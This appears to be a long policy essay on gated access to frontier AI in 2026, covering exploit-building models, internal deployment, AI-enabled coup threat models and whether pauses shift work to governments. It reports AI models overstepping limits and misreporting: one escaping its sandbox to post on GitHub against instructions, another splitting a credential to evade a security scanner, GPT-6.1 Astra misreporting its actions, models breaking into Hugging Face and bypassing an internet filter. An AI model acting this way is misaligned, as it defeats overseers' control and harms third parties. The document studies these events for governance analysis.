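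Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built eight working exploits from them by itself. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, it built eight complete attacks that gave a low-level user full control of the machine. Anthropic's publicly available models could also build exploits when the company turned off their safeguards, but they built fewer.

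By October an open model could do similar work. Epoch gave GLM-5.3 access to security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but not yet delivered to users. The model built working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A Russian-language report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), adds that each attack took 12 to 48 hours to build and could read files on a victim's computer after one visit to a web page.

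The result has limits. Every attack also needed a previously unpublished flaw, which GLM-5.3 found again each time. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after Epoch reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after Epoch had spent about $100,000. Kumari reports that Anthropic did get a smaller GLM-5.3 model to exploit two known Chrome flaws for $20.40, but with some human help and public information about an already disclosed flaw.

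The second race changes the answer for the browser in the worked example. The first calculation gave it 85 days to spare. But if users take 14 days to install an update and an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw it fixes, users are exposed for 12 days after every such fix. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix ships to protect people who update slowly, but this helps less when the code change itself is public.

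Gating also gives some protection against attackers who study new patches. They could not download GLM-5.3 for this purpose until late August, so a fix that Mozilla shipped in April probably carried less risk than the same fix in October. Defenders gain most from the head start by finishing repairs early in it, and software makers can help by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

### Ways around the gate

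All the lag estimates measure the time until a public equivalent appears, but someone who steals a gated model's weights has the capability at once and has no reason to announce it. If a gated cyber model leaked after 12 days, as Stable Diffusion did, every result in the table would turn negative, at least against anyone who had the weights. A stolen login does less damage because the developer can close the account once it notices the theft.

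Attackers might also copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did poorly on exploits. If Moonshot used distillation, Kimi K3 could learn only from the answers Moonshot received, and companies withhold most exploit work from ordinary customers. Gating would then delay those who copy a model as well as those who use it directly.

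But developers can improve their models' hacking skills without using a rival model's answers. According to Axios, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The company says the gains came from adding training tasks and computing power to GLM-5.2, without replacing the underlying model. Restricting access to American models would not have prevented this training.

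Bypassed safeguards matter for the models that companies sell to everyone. Anthropic could strengthen Fable 5's safeguards after Amazon's finding because it hosted the model. A developer that releases open weights can't do this for copies people have already downloaded. Anthropic found that fairly simple methods defeated the safeguards of GLM-5.3, and that a version with weakened refusals kept most of the model's abilities. Once a model like this is public, its refusals add little to defenders' head start.

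The release of an open model also helps defenders who were excluded from gated access. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. The article also includes the reply that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. An excluded hospital may not get a comparable tool until the head start ends, when attackers have it too.

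### Does the result carry over to biology?

AISI cautions that its cyber lag is not evidence about other capabilities, so the lag in biology has to be measured separately. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and had since exceeded it by up to 60%. But making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, which could lengthen defenders' head start.

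Repair is much harder in biology than in software. A software company can write one fix and send copies to millions of machines, whereas defenders against a pathogen would have to develop a vaccine or drug, test it, manufacture it and get it to people. They may also not know which pathogen to prepare for. Repair could easily take longer than a lag of four to eight months.

Some defences are more like a software patch. One change to the screening of synthetic DNA orders, for example, protects against many would-be attackers. Better ventilation and disease monitoring also work against more than one pathogen. But people have to build and pay for these defences, and access to a stronger model speeds up only part of that work.

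Gating in biology therefore has to work mainly by keeping the capability away from dangerous people. The delay still helps, because fewer people can attempt an attack while it lasts. But if an open model reaches the same level before the defences are ready, the full risk remains, whereas in cybersecurity developers may at least have patched browsers and servers by then.

### What data would settle it

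The most useful record would give four dates for each serious flaw: when somebody found it, when they told the software's maker, when the maker released a fix, and when 90% of affected machines had installed it. Companies that deliver automatic updates can estimate the last date from their own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish the totals by type of software without describing any flaw. If most hospital devices still lacked the fixes after 28 August, Glasswing's head start was too short for those devices, even if its members found many bugs.

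To measure what open models can do, independent testers would need to run each leading one on private tasks as soon as its weights appear. They should give open and closed models the same budget and effort, and score finding vulnerabilities, building exploits and completing attacks separately. They could also run older models on the code that Mythos Preview examined, with the same budget, to show how much of the rise in vulnerability reports came from the spending.

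These figures would not show whether the repairs prevented attacks. Because Glasswing admitted members in two waves, investigators could make a partial comparison by counting break-ins at organisations that joined in April, those that joined in June, and similar ones that never joined. They could also check whether the attackers used flaws that Mythos Preview had already found elsewhere. A simple count would be misleading because Anthropic chose the first members for their importance, which also makes them attractive targets. Assigning some places by lottery among equally qualified applicants would make the comparison more reliable.

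## Do hidden tiers of access already exist without a pause?

The last section counted defenders' head start from the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's own staff had the model before then. Developers normally use a new model themselves before they sell or announce it, so most customer programmes already have a tier of access above them.

The objection that a pause would lead companies to hide their strongest models is weaker if they already keep those models out of public view for months. A pause would then make matters worse only if it hid more capable models, hid them for longer or made them harder to discover.

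### Why developers use models before release

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argued that internal deployment (a developer's own use of its models) had almost no governance.

Some internal use is necessary. A developer has to test a model before release, and staff who use it in their daily work find faults that formal tests miss. A company may also have a working model long before it has finished the safeguards that customers need.

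Companies also have commercial reasons to restrict access. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and a model that can do part of their work helps a company build its next model sooner. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. They expected companies to start keeping their best models for themselves, because selling them would give competitors the same help. That has not happened in every case, since OpenAI and Anthropic both put new flagship models on sale in 2026.

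The internal version of a model can differ from the one customers get. For research, developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that an internal model may be able to read a company's private code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems. A customer's chatbot cannot do these things on the company's servers.

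### Unreleased models in 2026

Outsiders usually learn about an internal model when its developer announces what it has achieved. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 out of 42 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The company did not reveal how the model differed from earlier ones or what each solution cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company ran an internal model in February 2026 on ten research-level problems that specialists had set as a challenge.

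The largest case came that autumn, when OpenAI claimed in September that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Later that month it said an internal model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, but it did not list them, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from a model it did not name.

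OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which customers can buy. If that figure is right, the hidden advantage came mostly from the model itself, not from an enormous amount of computing for each problem.

Outsiders can check the proofs more easily than they can check the model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. It did not publish its prompts or the computing it used on each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that until people can use the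 model and replicate the results, they should treat as unverified any claim that a single AI agent solved a problem in one attempt.

OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave no release date. The model was still unreleased on 31 October, according to Resident's *The Day Artificial Intelligence Challenged the Greatest Minds in Mathematics* (2026).

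OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes another internal model, which could work for very long periods without supervision. OpenAI had announced in May that this model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company then found problematic behaviour during limited internal use that its earlier tests had missed.

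In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. Under the contest's rules, participants had to submit results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code, and the model followed those rules instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off outside sites, and then posted its work on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Several later record-breaking entries used the idea, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

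In another task, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so that the scanner would not recognise it.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built new tests from these failures. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, instead of judging one action at a time, and can stop the model. It restored limited access several weeks before the July post. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and the company considered the missed ones minor.

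This is a rare public example of a developer restricting its own use of a model. But OpenAI decided when to stop, what to fix and when to start again, and the public heard about the pause only after it had ended.

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company wanted development to be safe internally too, but that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar", according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, which cites CNBC.

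Jain's comment implies that a model can fail the standard for release and still be acceptable for internal use. A developer that shelves a release can also keep using and training the model. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable.

### How long the private lead lasts

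OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was available internally for about six months before its release. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that Anthropic had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

GPT-6 Astra had a shorter documented gap of 33 days. On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and Willison (2026) quotes the company as crediting the results to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access to Astra on 3 September.

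| Model | Earliest public date for internal use | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About six months before release | March 2023 | About 6 months |
| Long-horizon model | May 2026 | Still internal on 20 July 2026 | At least 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 | 3 September 2026, to selected organisations | At least 33 days |
| Mathematics model | September 2026 | Still unreleased on 31 October 2026 | At least a month |
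| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | Planned for October 2026, then shelved | No end date |

The 2026 figures are minimums, because a company has to use a model for a while before it has results to announce. OpenAI's staff may have had Astra for weeks or months before August. Even two months would be a substantial lead, given that the cautious estimate of Glasswing's whole head start was 143 days.

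### Existence, capability and users

A model can be hidden in three ways. The public may not know that it exists, what it can do, or who uses it and for what purpose. A register of models would show which models exist, independent tests would show what they can do, and audited usage records would show who uses them.

By this classification, OpenAI's unreleased models of 2026 were only partly hidden:

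| Model | Existence | Capability | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model | Public from May | Partly public: one mathematical result in May and its failures in July | Hidden, apart from OpenAI's statement that internal access was limited |
| GPT-6 Astra before release | Public by 1 August | Partly public: ten results that OpenAI selected | Hidden |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Public by 28 September | Partly public: more about its faults than its abilities | Hidden |
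| Mathematics model | Public from September, but without a name | Partly public: hundreds of results, but no outside test of the model | Hidden |

Selected results give a distorted picture of capability. Willison pointed out that OpenAI said each of its ten August results cost under $2,000, but didn't say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on and failed to solve. The October release was better in this respect, because readers could compare the published results with the 4,000 problems attempted. A hospital couldn't learn from either release whether the same model could break into its network.

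The table cannot include models whose existence is still secret. The nearest case from 2026 is an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It played a leading role in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. Outsiders learned of its role because the victim was another company. If the model had stayed inside OpenAI's network, OpenAI could have kept the incident private for much longer.

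OpenAI dominates these examples partly because it announces so much of its internal work. Other developers have unreleased models too. Axios' *AI is changing math* (September 2026) included an unreleased research model among the advances in mathematics at OpenAI's competitors. A developer that published nothing about its hidden models would look more open in a count of known ones, because its models would be missing from the count.

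Secrecy about users also covers people outside the companies. US officials have chosen some early users using unpublished criteria. In classified military work, all three facts can be secret at once.

### Could a few people use a hidden model to take power?

Some researchers fear that exclusive access could threaten democracy even if the AI does exactly what its users want. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, make an argument that runs roughly like this:

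1. Anyone who wants to seize power illegitimately has needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and technicians.
2. These people can refuse, leak the plan or change sides, which makes a coup difficult.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI could do much of their work, such as planning, hacking, surveillance and eventually fighting.
4. A small group that alone controlled such AI would need far fewer people, and its opponents would have nothing comparable.

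Suppose a government official wants to disable the opposition's communications before a disputed election. Today the official needs a team of hackers, people to manage them and somebody to pay them, any of whom could tell a journalist. With an unrestricted copy of Heron, the imaginary model that finds security flaws, the official might need only one engineer.

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes exclusive access as one of several dangers. Developers could also build AI systems that openly obey one leader instead of the law, or someone could secretly give a system a loyalty that its other users cannot detect. Stix and colleagues describe how an employee might plant such a loyalty by tampering with the training of the next model, so that each generation passes it on. They also worry that a company could use AI to speed up its own AI research and gain a great deal of power before outsiders noticed,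 because no new product would reveal the progress.

The main question is how long exclusive access lasts. On the estimates in the last section, open models trailed closed ones by roughly four to eight months, and rival companies may be closer. Plotters would have to act before others caught up or use their lead to get further ahead. A lead of a few months could become much larger if AI can greatly speed up AI research, but if progress still depends on chips, slow experiments and human judgment, competitors could catch up before the plotters had a decisive advantage.

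The need for physical force is another difficulty for the argument. Software cannot occupy a parliament, and anyone who built thousands of armed robots would probably attract attention, so a company's executives would still need soldiers or police to cooperate. A head of government already commands them, so this objection is more reassuring about companies than about states.

Plotters who relied on current models would also seriously risk failure or exposure, because the models are unreliable. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, sometimes misreported its actions and exceeded its instructions. This protection is temporary, since developers are trying to make models follow instructions more reliably. A model that refuses illegal orders would be a better safeguard, provided that insiders could not replace it with a helpful-only version.

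These doubts make a coup by a few people at an AI company look unlikely with the models of 2026. The case for precautions is stronger than the case for expecting a coup, because precautions impose little burden and also reduce ordinary misuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent parties, so that no one group has sole access. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each employee only the access their job requires. They also propose a team to monitor internal use, a board to supervise decisions about it, and confidential reports to selected government agencies. In effect, a company would have to vet its own staff much as Anthropic and OpenAI now vet customers.

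### What companies must disclose

Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that most could be read as covering internal use. Kwon and Casper looked more closely at the main rules of 2025 and found large gaps even where a law mentions internal use.

| Law or code | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use; incident reports, normally within 15 days; protection for some whistleblowers | A register of developers, and any independent check of the summaries |
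| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; registration of large developers | A list of their internal models, protection for whistleblowers, and models with no connection to New York |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A general safety framework, and reports of serious incidents throughout a model's life | A detailed report on any model that the developer has not put on the market |

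The two American laws require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines the word, so a company could reasonably disagree with a regulator about whether fifty researchers using a model for a month counts.

Officials receive the quarterly summaries in confidence, and the summaries give the company's conclusions without the underlying test data. A developer must publish a report on a model only when it offers that model to outsiders. Under the Californian law, OpenAI could therefore have told state officials in September about the risks of its internal models without telling the public that the mathematics model existed.

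Internal models can also change between reports. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. Each change may look too small to report, but by March the system could be much more capable. European developers must update their assessments when a model's capabilities change materially, but they judge for themselves whether a change is material.

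European law is less clear about whether internal models are covered. The AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", with a narrow exception for systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a company using a model to speed up commercial AI development should not qualify for the exception, but nobody has yet tested that reading.

A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights. But officials would first have to know which company to ask, and they would have no sign of a model used only inside the company that built it. Nuclear regulation avoids this problem by placing inspectors at the plant. A similar system for AI would need inspectors who could see a company's computing records and ask which models its staff were running.

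These rules reveal little about what states do with AI, because the duties fall on developers. If a company supplies a frontier model to a government agency, this should count as deployment to a third party under the two American laws, which would require the company to publish a report on the model. Neither law requires the agency to disclose that it uses the model, or for what purpose. The EU AI Act goes further and excludes systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes.

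## Would a pause or treaty move frontier work into government programmes?

If a pause copied the EU AI Act's military exclusion, companies would have to stop training frontier models while the armed forces could continue. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists this among fourteen ways a pause could backfire.

### The exemption and the secret programme

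Bostrom says an exemption for national security would push AI work from the civilian sector into the military. The work might then focus more on destructive uses, with less transparency and democratic oversight, and it might become easier for a small group to seize power. He adds that alignment work, which tries to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, might be less competent. He doesn't explain why, but one likely reason is that outsiders could not test a classified model as Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5.

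Suppose the United States banned companies from training models like the imaginary Heron, but exempted the Pentagon. The ban would leave Heron's developer with idle chips and engineers. A defence contract would put both back to work, and the Pentagon could have Heron's successor a year later.

Removing the exemption could give governments a reason to cheat. Bostrom warns that an international agreement could become a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each can gain by breaking the deal. The United States and China might both prefer halting together to racing, but each might like it even better if the other stopped while its own work continued in secret. Some parties would then move their work into covert programmes, and accusations of cheating could lead to conflict.

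Bostrom's paper is mostly about how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live without it and 1,400 with it, so building it immediately lengthens the average life unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds about 97% (1 − 40/1,400). In his more detailed models, the best course is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. The objection about governments doesn't depend on these calculations, because someone willing to wait fifty years can still worry about who would do the work in the meantime.

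Opponents of a pause raised similar worries in 2023, arguing that it would drive research underground and into countries with looser rules. Illegal labs could rent computers abroad over the internet, and the least cautious researchers could work remotely for foreign labs. Governments outside the pause would have a reason to fund AI research while their rivals paused. These opponents were mainly concerned with private labs and foreign competitors, while Bostrom's argument also includes the pausing state's own military.

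In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky (2023), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said he would support a global pause that covered more capable models, the chips for training them and better algorithms. He was less sure about partial pauses. He thought that if only some countries paused, many researchers might go elsewhere, and that if a pause relied on voluntary compliance, careful people would drop out while the rest raced ahead.

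Even so, Karnofsky thought an American ban on training beyond the state of the art would probably be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement at first and no foreign partners. He expected it to send a strong signal to other countries. But he thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it and enforcement was spotty. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

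### Four routes into government hands

Frontier work could end up in a government programme in four ways. The law might exempt the state, the state might take over a company's staff and computers, a party to an agreement might cheat, or the work might move abroad. How likely each is depends on who is pausing. Bostrom distinguishes a leading company that spends its lead on extra precautions, a moratorium by one government, and an international prohibition.

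| Route | One company pauses | One state imposes a pause | Several states agree to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal exemption | Does not arise, because there is no law | Most likely, because the state writes its own exception | Possible if every party wants one |
| State takeover | Possible if the government needs what the company has stopped making | More likely, because staff and chips are idle | Possible if a party leaves the agreement |
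| Secret cheating | No state has a promise to break | Companies may hide work from the state | The main danger |
| Relocation abroad | Rivals gain, including those in the same country | Foreign rivals gain | Work moves to countries that have not signed |

Exempting governments from a pause would move frontier work into their programmes only if the exemption covered training. A defence ministry allowed to train new models could extend its lead over the public every year. That lead would stop growing if the ministry could only keep using existing models, as everyone could under Barnett's proposal. The ministry would still need chips and skilled engineers for training, but companies would have plenty of both to offer during a pause.

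A government acting alone can exempt its own programme without another country's agreement. In treaty talks, each side has a reason to refuse the other's exemption, because that exemption is a threat to it. They might still agree to exempt both armies if each valued its own programme more than it feared its rival's.

To take over an AI company, a government needs a motive, a legal power and people willing to do the work. The motive can exist without a pause. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let it use the company's technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. A government that can get what it wants from another company has less need to take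 one over, so a pause that stopped every company could make a takeover more attractive.

The US government may also already have the legal power it would need, because it can take private property for public use if it pays compensation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions this power as a possible way to bring AI chips together under a treaty. The proposal would let private owners keep their data centres. But states would have 120 days to locate every sizeable group of AI chips, list it and move it to a declared site, so a government that later left the treaty would know what it could seize.

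Governments can take over chips more easily than engineers, who can refuse the work. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to resist pressure from the military to loosen restrictions on how it uses AI. Normally, an engineer who refuses military work can join another lab. During a pause, the government might be the only employer still training frontier models, which would weaken the engineer's position.

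Secret cheating requires an agreement to break, and a government that believes it will gain more than it risks. Let *G* be what the state would gain from a secret lead, *C* the cost if others catch it in time to stop it, and *p* the chance that they do. Cheating pays when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *C*

which means that *p* must be at least *G*/(*G* + *C*) to deter it. If the state thinks the lead is worth four times the punishment, the other parties need at least an 80% chance of catching it in time. Fear raises the bar further, because a state that suspects its rivals of cheating sees more to gain from a secret programme of its own. The value of *p* depends on how well the parties can track chips and inspect sites.

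The punishment for breaking a treaty may be mild. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes as a pessimistic case that states cannot switch off one another's chips. A great power's main reason to comply would then be the damage to its reputation if others discovered a violation. That damage matters most if states with advanced AI still benefit from trading with other states, which Finke considers uncertain.

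A state can also leave a treaty openly. Finke recommends letting parties withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study. Finke bases the figure on how quickly a data centre can be built. Companies usually plan on at least a year for the largest ones, but one company finished a frontier site in about four months. With that much notice, members could respond if a country outside the agreement started building. But the same clause would let a member legally begin a national programme four months after giving notice.

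Frontier work would relocate only if someone outside the pause had chips, skilled people and a reason to continue. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. These estimates cover only the time to reach today's frontier, because nobody knows how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

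Work that moves abroad does not necessarily move into a government programme. If American companies paused and the Chinese company Z.ai kept releasing models as it did GLM-5.3, the strongest new model might be available for anyone to download. This would be bad for a pause meant to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, but the model would be public rather than confined to a hidden tier. The objection about government programmes applies only if the host state takes control of the work or classifies it.

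### Whom the proposals would bind

Two draft treaties specify whether their limits apply to states themselves. The earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), was written at the AI company Conjecture. It would require states to "prohibit the civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations performed by the chips). Another clause bans human-level AI for either purpose. The rules would therefore cover defence ministries as well as companies.

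Miotti's compliance checks are much less detailed. States would report their own large concentrations of advanced chips and negotiate later over access for independent investigators and an international agency. The draft therefore removes the legal exemption but leaves the problem of secret cheating largely to future talks.

Scher and colleagues use the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Under their draft, "Each Party agrees to not conduct training runs above these thresholds" and must also stop anyone in its territory from conducting them. Unlike Miotti, they would ban research on better AI algorithms, because models could keep improving if only computing power were limited.

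For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state would have to submit its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run before it started. The Pentagon would therefore need Chinese approval to train a medium-sized model to read satellite images, and the Chinese army would need American approval to do the same. Defence ministries would have reason to ask for an exemption.

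Under the draft, sites that are sensitive for national security might get more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. They would still have to obey the ceiling, but other parties would have less opportunity to check in person. A technical body could also allow exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The United States and China could each veto these exceptions, so neither could use them to exempt its own military without the other's consent.

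The proposals that attracted the most attention in 2026 were less specific. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view among industry leaders that AI might soon need to slow down, but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

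The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly endorsed the petition, pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asked for mechanisms to use later and did not call for a slower pace now. The petition also left open whether those mechanisms would apply to the government that received it.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists its three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to hosting the evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do so too. The campaign group PauseAI goes further and wants a treaty that halts training of the most powerful general-purpose models. Its 2023 proposal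 did not cover research on new chips, so a state that cheated could have used better hardware each year.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What it means for states and their militaries |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti (2023) | States that sign, and everyone under their control | The ban names military as well as civilian systems |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | States that sign, and everyone under their control | States must obey the limits, but sensitive sites may get lighter physical inspection |
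| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | Nobody yet | The request leaves this open |
| Amodei's essay (September 2026) | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promises to host evaluators | Depends on what governments agree later |
| PauseAI | States, through a treaty | The central demand makes no exception for them |

Bostrom's objection to an exemption therefore does not apply to the two treaty drafts as written. But negotiators could add an exemption, and the governments that would have to sign have the most to gain from one. A vague proposal is more vulnerable to this, because its supporters have no agreed text to defend when a defence ministry asks for an exemption.

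### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, and OpenAI had earlier suspended internal access to its long-horizon model. In August, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused the reinforcement learning used to prepare its latest models for release for two weeks. In this training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

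Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, described a pause of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments. The company had also halted cyber evaluations by outsiders. Neither company stopped selling its existing models.

A broader pause at OpenAI followed in September. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer, when OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training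 once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

Other work continued around these pauses. OpenAI gave selected organisations access to GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after lifting the August hold. It announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, but that date does not show when the model was trained or when the September pause ended.

As far as is publicly known, neither company handed any of the halted work to a government. This is only weak evidence against Bostrom's objection, because the conditions for a transfer hardly existed. Both companies paused voluntarily and kept their staff, chips and model weights. The US government could still use other companies' models and had little reason to build a replacement. Two weeks was also too short to build a data centre, since even the fastest frontier site took about four months. If a government had secretly taken over some of the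 work, the public would probably not know.

The pauses also provide no evidence of what would happen if the law stopped every company at once. Testing that would require a halt long enough for investors to lose patience and engineers to look for other jobs. Researchers could then count the engineers who moved to government agencies or defence contractors, and measure how much idle computing power the state rented. Employment and procurement records would show some of this, but would omit classified contracts.

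Bostrom thinks a pause by the leading company is relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Ending at that point also limits how much the pause can achieve. He wrote that it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead was a few months. OpenAI's pauses fit his description of such a pause fairly well, because they required no new law and OpenAI decided what they covered.

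### Talks between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between several states would probably have to start with the United States and China. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

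Neither a channel nor a dialogue limits what the two countries may train. The day after the announcement, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). The name the Chinese government chose did not commit it to treating superintelligence as a separate problem, although it said it valued Washington's use of the term.

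The incident channel could still help with one of Bostrom's worries, that states might accuse each other of cheating and come into conflict. Suppose American analysts saw a sudden rise in power use at a Chinese data centre during a pause. With a working channel, they could ask about it before their government responded in public. An explanation would give the two sides something to check, though it would not prove that the site was complying with the pause.

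Bostrom describes a modest agreement that such talks could lead to. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced when dangerous systems came within reach, both governments could pause large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors confirming that the biggest AI centres were idle. This would be easier to negotiate than a global ban lasting decades. It would not cover smaller secret sites or third countries, so it could delay a race but not end it.

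### Would a race keep governments out?

Supporters of a pause can reply that governments may take control of frontier AI even without a pause. Scher and colleagues expect that, on the current path, a private company would build superintelligence, possibly in partnership with government agencies and with little public oversight, and that one to ten people might control it. They accept that some parts of their treaty, such as monitoring training and tracking researchers, could help an authoritarian government, but they think the AI race carries a much greater risk of authoritarianism.

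Events in 2026 support part of the reply. The Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two models, and officials reportedly approved OpenAI's early customers one by one, even though no pause was in force. A government has a reason to control any model that gives its owner a military advantage, however quickly the industry is moving. Racing may strengthen that reason, because each new model increases the advantage.

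A pause that exempted the military would go further than the controls of 2026. During a race, commercial models compete with the state's and give the public some idea of what AI can do, and open-weight developers usually match the leading models within months. If every company stopped while the military continued, the public would lose this point of comparison. The state's programme would be the only one at the frontier, though it might progress more slowly without the income that companies earn from customers.

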